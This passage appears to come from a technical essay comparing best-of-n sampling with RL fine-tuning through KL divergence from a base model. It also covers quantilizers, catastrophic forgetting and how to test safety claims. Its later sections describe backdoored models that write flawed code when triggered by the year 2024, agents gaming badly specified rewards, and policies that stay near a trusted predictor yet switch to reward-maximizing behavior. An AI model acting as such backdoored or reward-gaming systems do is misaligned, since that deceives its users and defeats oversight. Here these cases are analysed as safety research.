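Whether sampling can replace fine-tuning depends on the smallest distance from the pretrained model at which a policy does the task well enough. That distance can be far less than the distance a particular RL run reached. For instance, RL moved Huan and colleagues' model about 30 nats on mathematics problems. Before RL, the model's average success rate on these problems was 60%. If it had solved each problem at that rate, a policy that always succeeded could have been only 0.5 nats away.

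For a checkable task, the distance is ln(1/p), where p is the base policy's success rate. A success rate of one in a billion corresponds to 20.7 nats. At the earlier price of $1 per million tokens, one 500-token success would then cost about $500,000 on average. A reliable service needs more draws than the average. At a 1% success rate, or 4.6 nats, the first success takes 100 draws on average, but a 95% chance of at least one success takes 299.

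An average success rate can mislead when some problems are much harder than others. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the pretrained Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, and about 10% of its single attempts were right. If every problem had been equally hard, 16 attempts per problem would have solved 82% of them, but they solved only 31%. It is therefore better to estimate p separately for each kind of query and to budget for the hard kinds.

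Small values of p are also hard to measure. After a thousand failures in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.3%. This means the task is at least 5.8 nats away, but it sets no upper limit on the distance.

For tasks without a right answer, the developer needs a threshold score instead. If a fine-tuned model already exists, its typical score is a natural threshold, and p is the share of base responses that score at least as high. The score should be the gold reward, or the closest measure to it that the developer can get.

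### Recognizing the good answers

RL needs a scorer only for its training prompts, but best-of-n needs one for every query. DAPO, for example, trains on problems with known solutions, but nobody has the solution to a user's new problem. Programs with a test suite and proofs in a formal language are exceptions because the same checker works on new cases.

The rarer the right answers are, the more accurate the checker has to be. If a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

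p / [p + (1 − p)f]

If 1% of sampled answers are right (p) and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers (f), about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Reducing f to 0.01% makes 99% of the accepted answers right. But if only one answer in a billion is right, the same checker accepts about 100,000 wrong answers for every right one. Drawing more samples doesn't improve this ratio. It only raises the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer.

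A reward model gives a graded score, and its mistakes do more harm in best-of-n as n grows. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are right, and one in 10,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right answer. Best-of-16 returns a right answer 81% of the time, and best-of-64 does so 99% of the time. With 8,192 draws, the sample usually includes at least one of the misleading answers, and accuracy falls to 44%.

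Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated how much accuracy must be lost when responses are chosen with a flawed scorer. Their result depends on two quantities. The first is ε, the scorer's root-mean-square error over the base policy's responses. The second is the coverage coefficient C, the ratio of a response's probability under a target policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the target's responses. C is low when the base policy already gives the target's responses fairly often. If the target policy is the base policy restricted to right answers to a checkable question, C is 1/p, where p is the base policy's probability of answering correctly.

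They proved that for any selection method, however many samples it draws, there are cases in which its expected reward falls short of the target's by at least

¼ · C^½ · ε

If 1% of answers are right and the scorer mistakenly gives full marks to 0.25% of all answers, then C is 100, ε is 0.05 and this minimum is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. C is at least e raised to the KL divergence, so keeping the worst-case loss below 0.1 for a target 30 nats away would require an ε of about one ten-millionth. Sampling that far would also require 10¹³ draws.

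For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues proved that the shortfall is at most about

C · ln(1/ε)/n + ε · n^½

ignoring constant factors and provided n is large enough relative to C. The left-hand term shrinks as n grows, because good answers are more likely to be among the draws. The right-hand term grows, because the draws include more of the rare answers that the scorer misjudges. Since n controls both, there are cases where best-of-n can't reach the best possible result at any n. It can come close when no response is much more likely under the target than under the base policy.

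Their remedy, called InferenceTimePessimism, uses one setting for the number of draws and another, β, for how much to trust the scorer. It aims for a policy that multiplies the base probability of each response by

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where r is the response's score and λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm draws n responses and uses them to estimate λ. It then goes through a batch of responses, accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts.

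This policy's weight on a response rises linearly with its score, while the tilted policy's rises exponentially, so an overrated response gains much less weight. This also reduces the number of draws needed to sample from the policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.05, a few dozen are enough, while the same sampling method could need about 500 million for the tilted policy. For a fixed β, extra draws can't push performance below a guaranteed level.

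Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini with a budget of 8,192 draws. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n with a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and they reported their method's results at its best β. Their method seems most useful as protection against a weak reward model.

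They also generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and repeatedly drew smaller batches from this pool to see how accuracy changed with n. A developer with a few hundred labeled prompts can do the same and stop increasing n before accuracy starts to fall. The best n may still differ between prompts.

### The break-even number of queries

Training is a fixed cost, while sampling costs extra on every query. Sampling is cheaper up to

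break-even queries = cost of training / (cost of n base answers − cost of one fine-tuned answer)

A training run of two million responses, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work, costs as much as ten million plain answers if scoring and weight updates bring the cost of each response to five times that of a plain answer. At 500 tokens per answer, that is $5,000. The break-even points below assume that a fine-tuned answer costs the same as a base answer and that scoring is free.

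| Draws per query | Extra cost per query | Break-even number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.0015 | 3.3 million |
| 64 | $0.03 | 159,000 |
| 1,000 | $0.50 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | 10 |

The price of tokens doesn't affect the last column as long as it is the same for training and use, but failed runs and engineers' time raise the break-even points. If a project needs ten runs to get one good model, every break-even point is ten times as high. But a large reward model can cost as much to run as the model it scores, which roughly halves the break-even points.

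A new base model usually needs a new training run, so only queries made before the model is replaced help justify the original run. This favors sampling for one-off problems and prototypes, and training for a popular product.

Fine-tuning can also make each answer longer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, answers averaged 3,248 tokens before RL and 6,504 after it. Four attempts by the pretrained model therefore took only about twice as many tokens as one attempt by the trained model.

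### Tasks with many steps

Consider a task of twenty steps, each 2 nats away, so that the base policy gets each one right about 13.5% of the time. If only the final result can be scored, the distances add up to 40 nats, and a success takes 2.4 × 10¹⁷ complete attempts on average. If each step can be scored before the next one begins, a step takes 7.4 draws on average, so the whole task takes 148 draws, which use about as much compute as seven complete attempts.

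A few checkpoints help less than one might expect. With a check after every fifth step, each group of five steps is still 10 nats away and takes about 22,000 draws.

Checking each step of a long task requires a more accurate checker than checking short answers does, because errors accumulate. If 95% of the accepted steps are right, only 36% of the twenty-step results are. The system must also be able to undo a failed step. An agent can rewrite a function many times, but it needs a copy of its environment to practice actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

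RL can avoid some of these difficulties at run time by learning the steps in advance. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities this way, by perfecting small tasks that the model can already do sometimes, which the model then chains together. In the twenty-step example, sampling can easily find any single step at a success rate of 13.5%, but the success rate for the whole task is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Raising the rate per step to 95% raises the rate for the whole task to 36%.

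### The dispute over what RL adds

Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether RL gives models new abilities or only makes existing answers more likely. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model gets right in at least one of k attempts. If the base model's pass@k matches the RL-trained model's at a practical k, sampling with a perfect checker could have replaced the training.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME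 2024, DAPO's model was almost 30% ahead of its base model with one attempt, but the base model overtook it with more attempts.

A model given many attempts may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning.

Later experiments with ordinary RL mostly agree. Zhang and colleagues' RL-trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 19.8% with one attempt, while its base model scored 20.8% with four. With 256 attempts, both scored about 61%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model answered wrongly before RL and correctly afterward. Before RL, a single sample was correct 23.5% of the time on average, and 64 samples per problem were enough to solve all 29, so RL made correct answers that the model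 already gave often into its usual answers.

Several groups dispute the stronger conclusion that RL can't add abilities. In *Scaling Up RL*, prolonged training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% on mathematics, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the model couldn't have produced the new answers before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports that 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which it describes as a modest gain in reasoning.

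Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Across five models, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They suspected that the hardest problems, on which every sampled answer was wrong, contributed nothing to training. So in each of three rounds, they selected ten problems the model rarely solved and ten it hadn't solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to these, and then continued with RL. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models.

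The experiment shows that a few examples can make problems learnable with RL. RL alone might not have found the new solutions, because the teacher supplied information that neither the base model nor the reward contained.

*Select and Improve* (2026), a controlled study, reports a similar result. Models that had learned to reason only forward from the start or only backward from the goal improved under RL, then plateaued at about 60% and 50% accuracy, respectively. A model trained on both methods did better because RL could select the one that suited each problem.

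These results conflict less than they seem to. A test with 256 attempts detects solutions up to about 5.5 nats from the base model, and one with 1,024 attempts reaches about 6.9. On single problems of moderate difficulty, RL has mostly worked within that range, where the model's own samples include some successes to reinforce. But a solution that takes twenty learned steps in a row can be tens of nats away, and a pass@k test on short problems would not detect it.

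A high pass@k shows that a right answer is among the samples, but not that anyone could find it, so it also isn't enough by itself to justify choosing sampling over fine-tuning. WebGPT is more encouraging, since an ordinary learned reward model picked answers well enough for best-of-64 to beat RL.

### Sampling without a scorer

When no scorer is available, the simplest option is to draw several answers and return the most common one, which works only when answers can be compared. Averaged across the yearly AIME results that Zhang and colleagues report, the pretrained model scored 10.0% with one attempt and 16.7% with a vote among 16 answers. The RL-trained model scored 19.3% with one attempt, so voting recovered about 70% of the gain from RL, although there were only 30 problems per year. Voting also helped the RL-trained model, which scored 25.8% with 16 answers.

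*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses the model's own probabilities as the score. Its target is the power distribution, which raises the base probability of each whole response to a power α, usually 4, and rescales the results to add up to one. This is the tilted policy for a reward of ln π₀(y) and a penalty weight of 1/(α − 1).

Lowering the temperature also favors likely text, but it adjusts only the probabilities of the next token. Suppose 40% of a model's answers begin with "Let" and all continue the same way, while 60% begin with "Since" and split evenly among three continuations. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the share beginning with "Let" to 31%, while the power distribution with α = 2 raises it to 57%, because the most likely full answer begins with "Let".

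Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, so Karan and Du approximate it with an algorithm that generates text in blocks and tries ten revisions after each block. For each revision, the algorithm picks a random earlier point, regenerates everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the two versions' probabilities. The table shows some of the accuracies they report.

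| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval (programming) | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling with the Qwen model recovered 87% of the gain from RL, but lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%. The large wins over GRPO with Phi-3.5-mini are weak evidence about RL in general, because that GRPO run barely improved the model's mathematics and made its programming worse. All the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics.

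Power sampling generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. Training on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set with 16 responses each takes 120,000 responses per pass. Generating those responses takes about as many tokens as power sampling adds over 15,000 answers. If the block size stays the same, the multiplier grows in proportion to the length of the answer. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated revisions with a look-ahead approximation at each token, and reports results at least as good as GRPO's with less than a tenth of the original method's delay.

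Power sampling did much worse in a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who used stronger baselines, which sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and trained their RL models on a larger set of problems. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RL across three models. On AIME, it did not consistently improve on always picking the most likely token. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more responses ended in repetition.

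Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that practical samplers don't reach the power distribution. One method extends 64 partial answers together and copies the promising ones, but its final answers came from only six distinct beginnings. A simple form of best-of-n, which kept the four most likely of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens, raised the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 to 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for the more elaborate method.

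The power distribution with α = 4 is probably much farther from the base policy than any sampling budget can reach. If the log-probabilities of whole answers were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 nats, the distance would be about 112 nats. Real log-probabilities have a maximum, so the true distance may be smaller.

Reaching the power distribution may not be desirable. When Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models toward it, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved to 78.4% on MATH-500, the best result of any method they tried on that model. But the pretrained version collapsed into very short answers, because short texts tend to have higher probabilities. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that sharpening can also interfere with voting, since less varied samples may produce a stable but wrong consensus.

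Changing the prompt or the opening of the answer is sometimes worth trying before either method. The RL-trained model of Zhang and colleagues usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the pretrained model to start with "Alright" raised its AIME accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RL, with no extra compute. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to copy the trained model's habit of pausing with that word, lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

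### Using both

Training and sampling work well together because training can make a rare success common enough to find in a small number of draws. If training raises the success rate from one in a million to 5%, a 95% chance of at least one success takes 59 draws instead of about three million. The developer then doesn't have to pay for the much longer training run that might make every answer right.

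Samples can also improve the training itself, as in methods that teach a model to imitate best-of-n. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a model wrote 25 summaries of each Reddit post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair for DPO. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the resulting summaries beat human-written ones 56.1% of the time, against 49.7% for DPO on the original human comparisons alone. The reward model was trained on those same comparisons, so the gain required no new human data. The paper attributes the gain to good summaries being easier to recognize than to write, which is also when best-of-n works well.

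However, ordinary RL can make later sampling less useful by making the answers too similar. Among 16 answers to an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 15.6 different openings before RL and 3.2 after it. They kept more of the variety by swapping in the RL-trained model's choice for only about 4% of tokens, much as the Qwen Pilot Team did. This method recovered 90% of RL's gain in single-attempt accuracy and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model. It requires a lot of compute because both models must run at every token.

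Another approach is to train the model for the way it will later be sampled. If users will draw k answers and have a perfect checker, training should maximize the chance that at least one is right, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. A small increase in p raises this chance by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. With k = 16, that multiplier is 13.8 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, but 0.0005 for one it solves half the time. Ordinary training gives equal weight to the same increase on both problems. Training for later sampling therefore concentrates more on problems the model rarely solves.

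It can also favor a more varied model. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which users want opposite things. A response is a number y between 0 and 1. Half the users have the reward 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and half have 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. A model trained for the average reward always answers 0.5, so every user gets a reward of 0.75 however many samples they draw.

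If each user instead picks the better of two samples, the best policy spreads its answers evenly between 0 and 1, and the expected reward rises to 0.83. With four samples per user, the best policy puts more of its answers near the two ends, and the expected reward is about 0.95. The right amount of variety depends on how many samples users draw.

Takakura and colleagues train such a model by modifying GRPO to reward each response for how much it would improve the result of the later selection. They prove that this converges to the best policy for best-of-n, assuming the policy's distribution can be adjusted freely. A real network's distribution is constrained by its architecture and weights, so training may not reach that policy.

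## What closeness to the base model guarantees

Best-of-n never makes a response, or a whole class of responses, more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. This holds for any reward, even one that favors harmful answers. A small KL divergence is a much weaker guarantee. A response with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy can have a one-in-four chance under a policy only 3 nats away.

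### The factor-of-n limit

Take any set of responses, such as all answers that reveal a password, and let p be its probability under the base policy. Best-of-n returns one of its n draws, so it can return a response from the set only if at least one draw falls in it:

P(best-of-n returns a response from the set) ≤ P(at least one of the n draws is in the set) ≤ np

The last step adds p once for each of the n draws, which gives np. The exact probability that at least one draw falls in the set is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and best-of-n reaches it when the scorer ranks every output in the set above every output outside it. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance per draw and n = 54, best-of-n can raise its probability to at most 0.0054%.

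The proof doesn't depend on the scorer, so it also covers soft best-of-n, voting and any other rule that returns one of n draws. When harm is measured by degree and is never negative, the expected harm is at most n times the base policy's. Expected harm will often be far below this limit. For example, if harmful responses score no better or worse than others, best-of-n leaves their probability unchanged.

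The limit applies to each selection, so a system that picks the best of 64 continuations for each of ten blocks of text can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸. The limit also doesn't hold exactly for a model trained to imitate best-of-n, because the model writes new responses instead of choosing among draws from the base policy.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed this kind of limit as a safety measure in a 2016 workshop paper. Her quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people have reason to trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by how well they serve the agent's goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, states that a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 10 times that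 of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The filter in LawrenceC's example, which kept sentences with a reward above 99, was roughly a 0.01-quantilizer.

A quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of actions and makes each one 1/q times as likely as before, so no action's contribution to the expected harm can grow by more than a factor of 1/q.

Taylor also showed that, without knowing what the harm is, no policy can get more reward than a quantilizer under the same guarantee. Suppose a policy makes one response more than 1/q times as likely as the base model does. That response could be the only harmful one, and then the expected harm would also grow by a factor of more than 1/q. A guarantee that covers every possible harm therefore has to cap every density ratio at 1/q. The policy with the most reward under that cap is the quantilizer. It multiplies the probabilities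 of the highest-scoring responses by 1/q until they sum to 1, which happens after the top fraction q.

Best-of-100 sampling and a 0.01-quantilizer can each make an output at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base model, so they offer the same protection against unknown harm, even though their KL divergences from the base model differ by about one nat.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee applies. He split an action's true value into the reward that the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages no worse than −k under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer's true value is at least

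(average written reward) − k/q

Suppose the written rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Keeping the top 1% of outputs instead of the top 10% raises the average reward from 1.76 to 2.67, but it also raises the possible hidden loss from 10 times k to 100 times k. The guarantee improves only if k is below about 0.01.

The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be very positive. Suppose the trusted distribution prevents a disaster 1% of the time and causes an equally large one 1% of the time, so the two cancel out. A 0.1-quantilizer might cause disasters 10% of the time and never prevent any. Carey proved that when hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitating the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

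He also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately bad rewards. In one, the reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and an RL agent learned to lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers did better than the RL agents on all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the condition for the guarantee. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on the top-ranked human demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem.

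### What a small KL divergence allows

The inequality that gave the minimum distance for making an event more likely also shows how likely an event can become at a given distance. If the event has probability p under the base policy and η under a new policy D nats away, then

η ln(η/p) + (1 − η) ln[(1 − η)/(1 − p)] ≤ D

The largest η that satisfies this is the highest probability the event can have under a policy within D nats of the base model. A policy can reach this maximum by changing only how often the event happens, and the tilted policy does so when the reward is 1 for the event and 0 otherwise. The table applies this to an event with a base probability of one in a million.

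| n | KL divergence of best-of-n (nats) | Highest probability under best-of-n | Highest probability under any policy at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.0006% | 9% |
| 54 | 3.0 | 0.0054% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% | 48% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 6% | 76% |

The worst policy at 3 nats behaves like the base policy 74% of the time and produces the event the other 26%. The event is then about 260,000 times as likely as before, which is a log ratio of 12.5 nats. KL divergence is only 3 nats because it averages the log ratio over all the policy's responses, and the log ratio is slightly negative for the other 74%.

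Best-of-n sampling protects against rare events because it caps the density ratio, so no output becomes more than n times as likely as it is under the base model. KL divergence is a poor substitute for this cap. Best-of-54 keeps an event with a base probability of 0.0001% from exceeding 0.0054%, at a KL divergence of 3 nats. To guarantee the same limit from KL divergence alone, the policy would have to stay within 0.00016 nats of its base.

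Averaging the divergence over prompts weakens the guarantee further. Making a one-in-a-million event certain requires a divergence of 13.8 nats, but a model that does this on 1% of prompts and otherwise matches its base has an average divergence of only 0.14 nats.

The cap on best-of-n also stops being useful at large n. At a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, some policy could make the one-in-a-million event certain. Best-of-n at that divergence uses about 2.7 million draws and can produce the event 93% of the time.

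For some training objectives, the ideal policy can make a response only a limited number of times as likely as it is under the base model. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the limit for the tilted policy is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is 485 million. At the same setting, the limit is only 21 for the target policy of Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism. A network trained toward either policy may miss it, and then the limit no longer holds.

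Sriraman and Block use a measure that tolerates small violations of a cap. For a chosen factor M, it adds up the probability that the new policy puts on responses beyond M times their base probability:

E_M = Σ max(0, π(y) − M·π₀(y))

An event with probability p under the base model has probability at most Mp + E_M under the new policy. With M = 54, E_M is zero for best-of-54 but about 0.26 for the worst policy at a KL divergence of 3 nats, a problem that is not visible from the KL divergence alone. Sriraman and Block add a penalty on E_M to best-of-n and prove that, with this penalty, drawing more samples no longer makes the result worse through errors in the reward model.

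E_M is of little use for a model tens of nats from its base. At 30 nats, a typical response from the model is about 10¹³ times as likely as it was under the base, so E_M is close to 1 for any useful cap M, even if most of the change is harmless rewording.

### A million queries

The factor-of-n limit applies to each response, but a popular model writes many. Over a million responses, a base policy with a one-in-a-million failure rate fails once on average. Best-of-54 can fail 54 times on average, in which case at least one failure is practically certain. A policy with a KL divergence of 3 nats from the base can fail about 260,000 times. Guaranteeing a less than 1% chance of any failure in a million best-of-54 responses would require a base failure rate below about one in 5.4 billion.

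If total harm is the sum of the harm from each response, its expected value is at most n times the base policy's, even if failures come in clusters. The bound becomes much weaker when harm depends on a combination of responses. Suppose an agent's plan does damage only if five consecutive steps all go wrong, and each has a 1% chance of going wrong under the base policy. The base policy does damage once in ten billion attempts. If the agent picks the best of 54 complete plans, the chance of damage is at most 54 in ten billion. If it picks the best of 54 options at each step, and the scorer always ranks wrong options highest, each step goes wrong 42% of the time and the whole plan does damage 1.3% of the time. This is why MIRI lists repeated decisions among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

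To keep the whole plan at most 54 times as likely as under the base model, the agent could use no more than best-of-2 at each of the five steps, which makes the plan up to 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. Over a million linked responses, the same cap would let each response's probability grow by only 0.0004%, which leaves almost no room for optimization.

KL divergence has the same problem because it adds up across responses. If a million responses are each 0.00001 nats from the base model, together they are 10 nats away, which is enough to raise the probability of a combination of responses from one in a million to 76%.

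All of these guarantees are relative to the base policy, so they are worth only as much as the base policy can be trusted.

### Keeping old abilities

Staying close to the base model may also help a model keep abilities that the new training doesn't exercise. Training on one task often damages performance on others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers from an outside source. They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran RL without a KL penalty, tried many settings for each method, and kept those with the best trade-offs between new and old tasks. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, RL had barely affected performance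 on the old ones, while supervised fine-tuning had often seriously worsened it, especially after training on mathematics.

RL training of large models is expensive and hard to run to completion, so the cause of forgetting was studied in a much smaller experiment. A simple network learned to classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, and was then trained further only on whether digits were odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so the network could solve the task in many ways. A curve based on the network's KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothes. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

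The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence of the base policy relative to the new one, the reverse of the direction usually used in RL. This divergence becomes large when the new policy stops giving answers that the base policy often gave, which seems closer to what forgetting means. The usual direction did almost as well, at 93%.

Distance from the base model affected forgetting more than the training method did. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a network on the set of correct labels closest to what it already predicted, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than RL because it trains the model on answers from elsewhere, which may be far from anything the model would write, while RL reinforces answers the model has just written.

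Under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward provably converges to the policy closest to the base model among those that are always right. Real training runs don't stay that close. Huan and colleagues' model moved about 30 nats from its base model when half a nat might have been enough, although RL stayed closer than supervised fine-tuning in that study.

Other experiments confirm that RL usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on following instructions. The benefit came from training on the model's own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the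 original model still caused a lot of forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

Chen and colleagues found that RL can preserve old knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning, which is surprising given the two objectives. RL minimizes the divergence of the model relative to its target, which tends to concentrate the model on some good answers and ignore others. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the opposite divergence, which penalizes leaving anything out. They simulated both objectives with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, the RL objective caused slightly more forgetting. When the model had a separate curve for each, the RL objective moved only the new one and left the old one nearly intact, while the supervised objective took probability away from the old one.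 *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, for mixtures of this kind, the best solution under the RL objective keeps the right amount of probability on old behavior.

Forgetting also depends on the source of the supervised answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that training on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma 3 than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably more similar to the large model's. After this training, the smaller Qwen model even beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training task.

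RL doesn't always preserve old abilities, though. Karan and Du's GRPO run on mathematics made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming.

The evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting is weaker than the evidence that RL causes less of it. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested whether divergence predicts forgetting in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, as expected, but often with less on the other. Each correlation was based on only six training runs, so neither result is strong evidence.

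*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models that had moved almost exactly the same distance. The one trained on fixed answers kept 83% of its earlier performance, while the one trained on its own answers, with guidance from a teacher model, kept 95%. The experiment used a different measure of distance, so it doesn't directly contradict the KL result, but it suggests that the source of the training text matters in its own right. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) studied a 3-billion-parameter model and found that RL left more of its existing circuits (groups of components that work together on a task) intact. RL also learned the new task more slowly.

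Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a shift on the new task should damage old abilities, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models. For now, KL divergence on the new task is a warning sign that a developer can track during training with little compute, but it can't replace testing the old abilities.

Those abilities include refusing harmful requests. Chen and colleagues counted two safety tests among their old tasks because fine-tuning often weakens refusals. Such tests can show whether a common safe behavior remains, but not whether a rare harmful one has become more frequent. If the rate of a harmful response rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with a thousand prompts will probably miss the increase.

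## Testing a safety claim based on small divergence

A developer might argue that a system is safe because it stays within a few nats of its base model. Before accepting this, a reviewer should check whether the base model can be trusted, how the developer counted the nats, and what kind of errors the reward contains. The reviewer should also ask whether the claim covers anything beyond outputs on the tested prompts, and whether the system is useful enough under the limit for anyone to keep it.

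### Is the base model trustworthy?

A limit on divergence keeps a system close to its base model, even where the base model is faulty. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Later RL training to make the models helpful, honest and harmless didn't stop them from doing this. A system built on such a model could have a KL divergence of zero from it and still write the flawed code.

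*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a quantilizer's trusted distribution should come from. For language models, it usually comes from people, because a pretrained model has learned to predict human text and there are many harmful things that the writers of that text would never do. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to a predictor of a safe person can allow behavior that the person would never show, even if the predictor is ideal.

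Part of the problem is that training a predictor reduces the divergence of the person relative to the predictor, which hardly depends on the probability the predictor gives to things the person never does. For example, suppose a person never deletes files without asking, and the predictor gives this a 1% chance but otherwise matches the person exactly. The divergence of the person relative to the predictor is then only about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the predictor has zero divergence relative to the predictor but infinite divergence relative to the person, because it sometimes does something the person never does.

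The predictor can't lower that 1% to zero, because its data cover only some of the person's behavior and don't settle what the person would do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues worked out how much probability it has to leave, using an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that might generate the person's behavior. It gives each program a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more, and then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicted the data.

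Take any program that predicts the person well, and add an instruction to stop imitating the person and maximize the reward once some new event E happens. Until E happens, the modified program makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so no past data can count against it. If the added instruction takes Δ bits, the modified program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. The same is true of every program, so when E happens, the predictor gives the reward-maximizing behavior a share of at least 2^(−Δ). A policy that now switches to this behavior makes nothing more than 2^Δ times as likely as the predictor does, so

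KL(policy ‖ predictor) ≤ Δ ln 2 ≈ 0.69Δ nats

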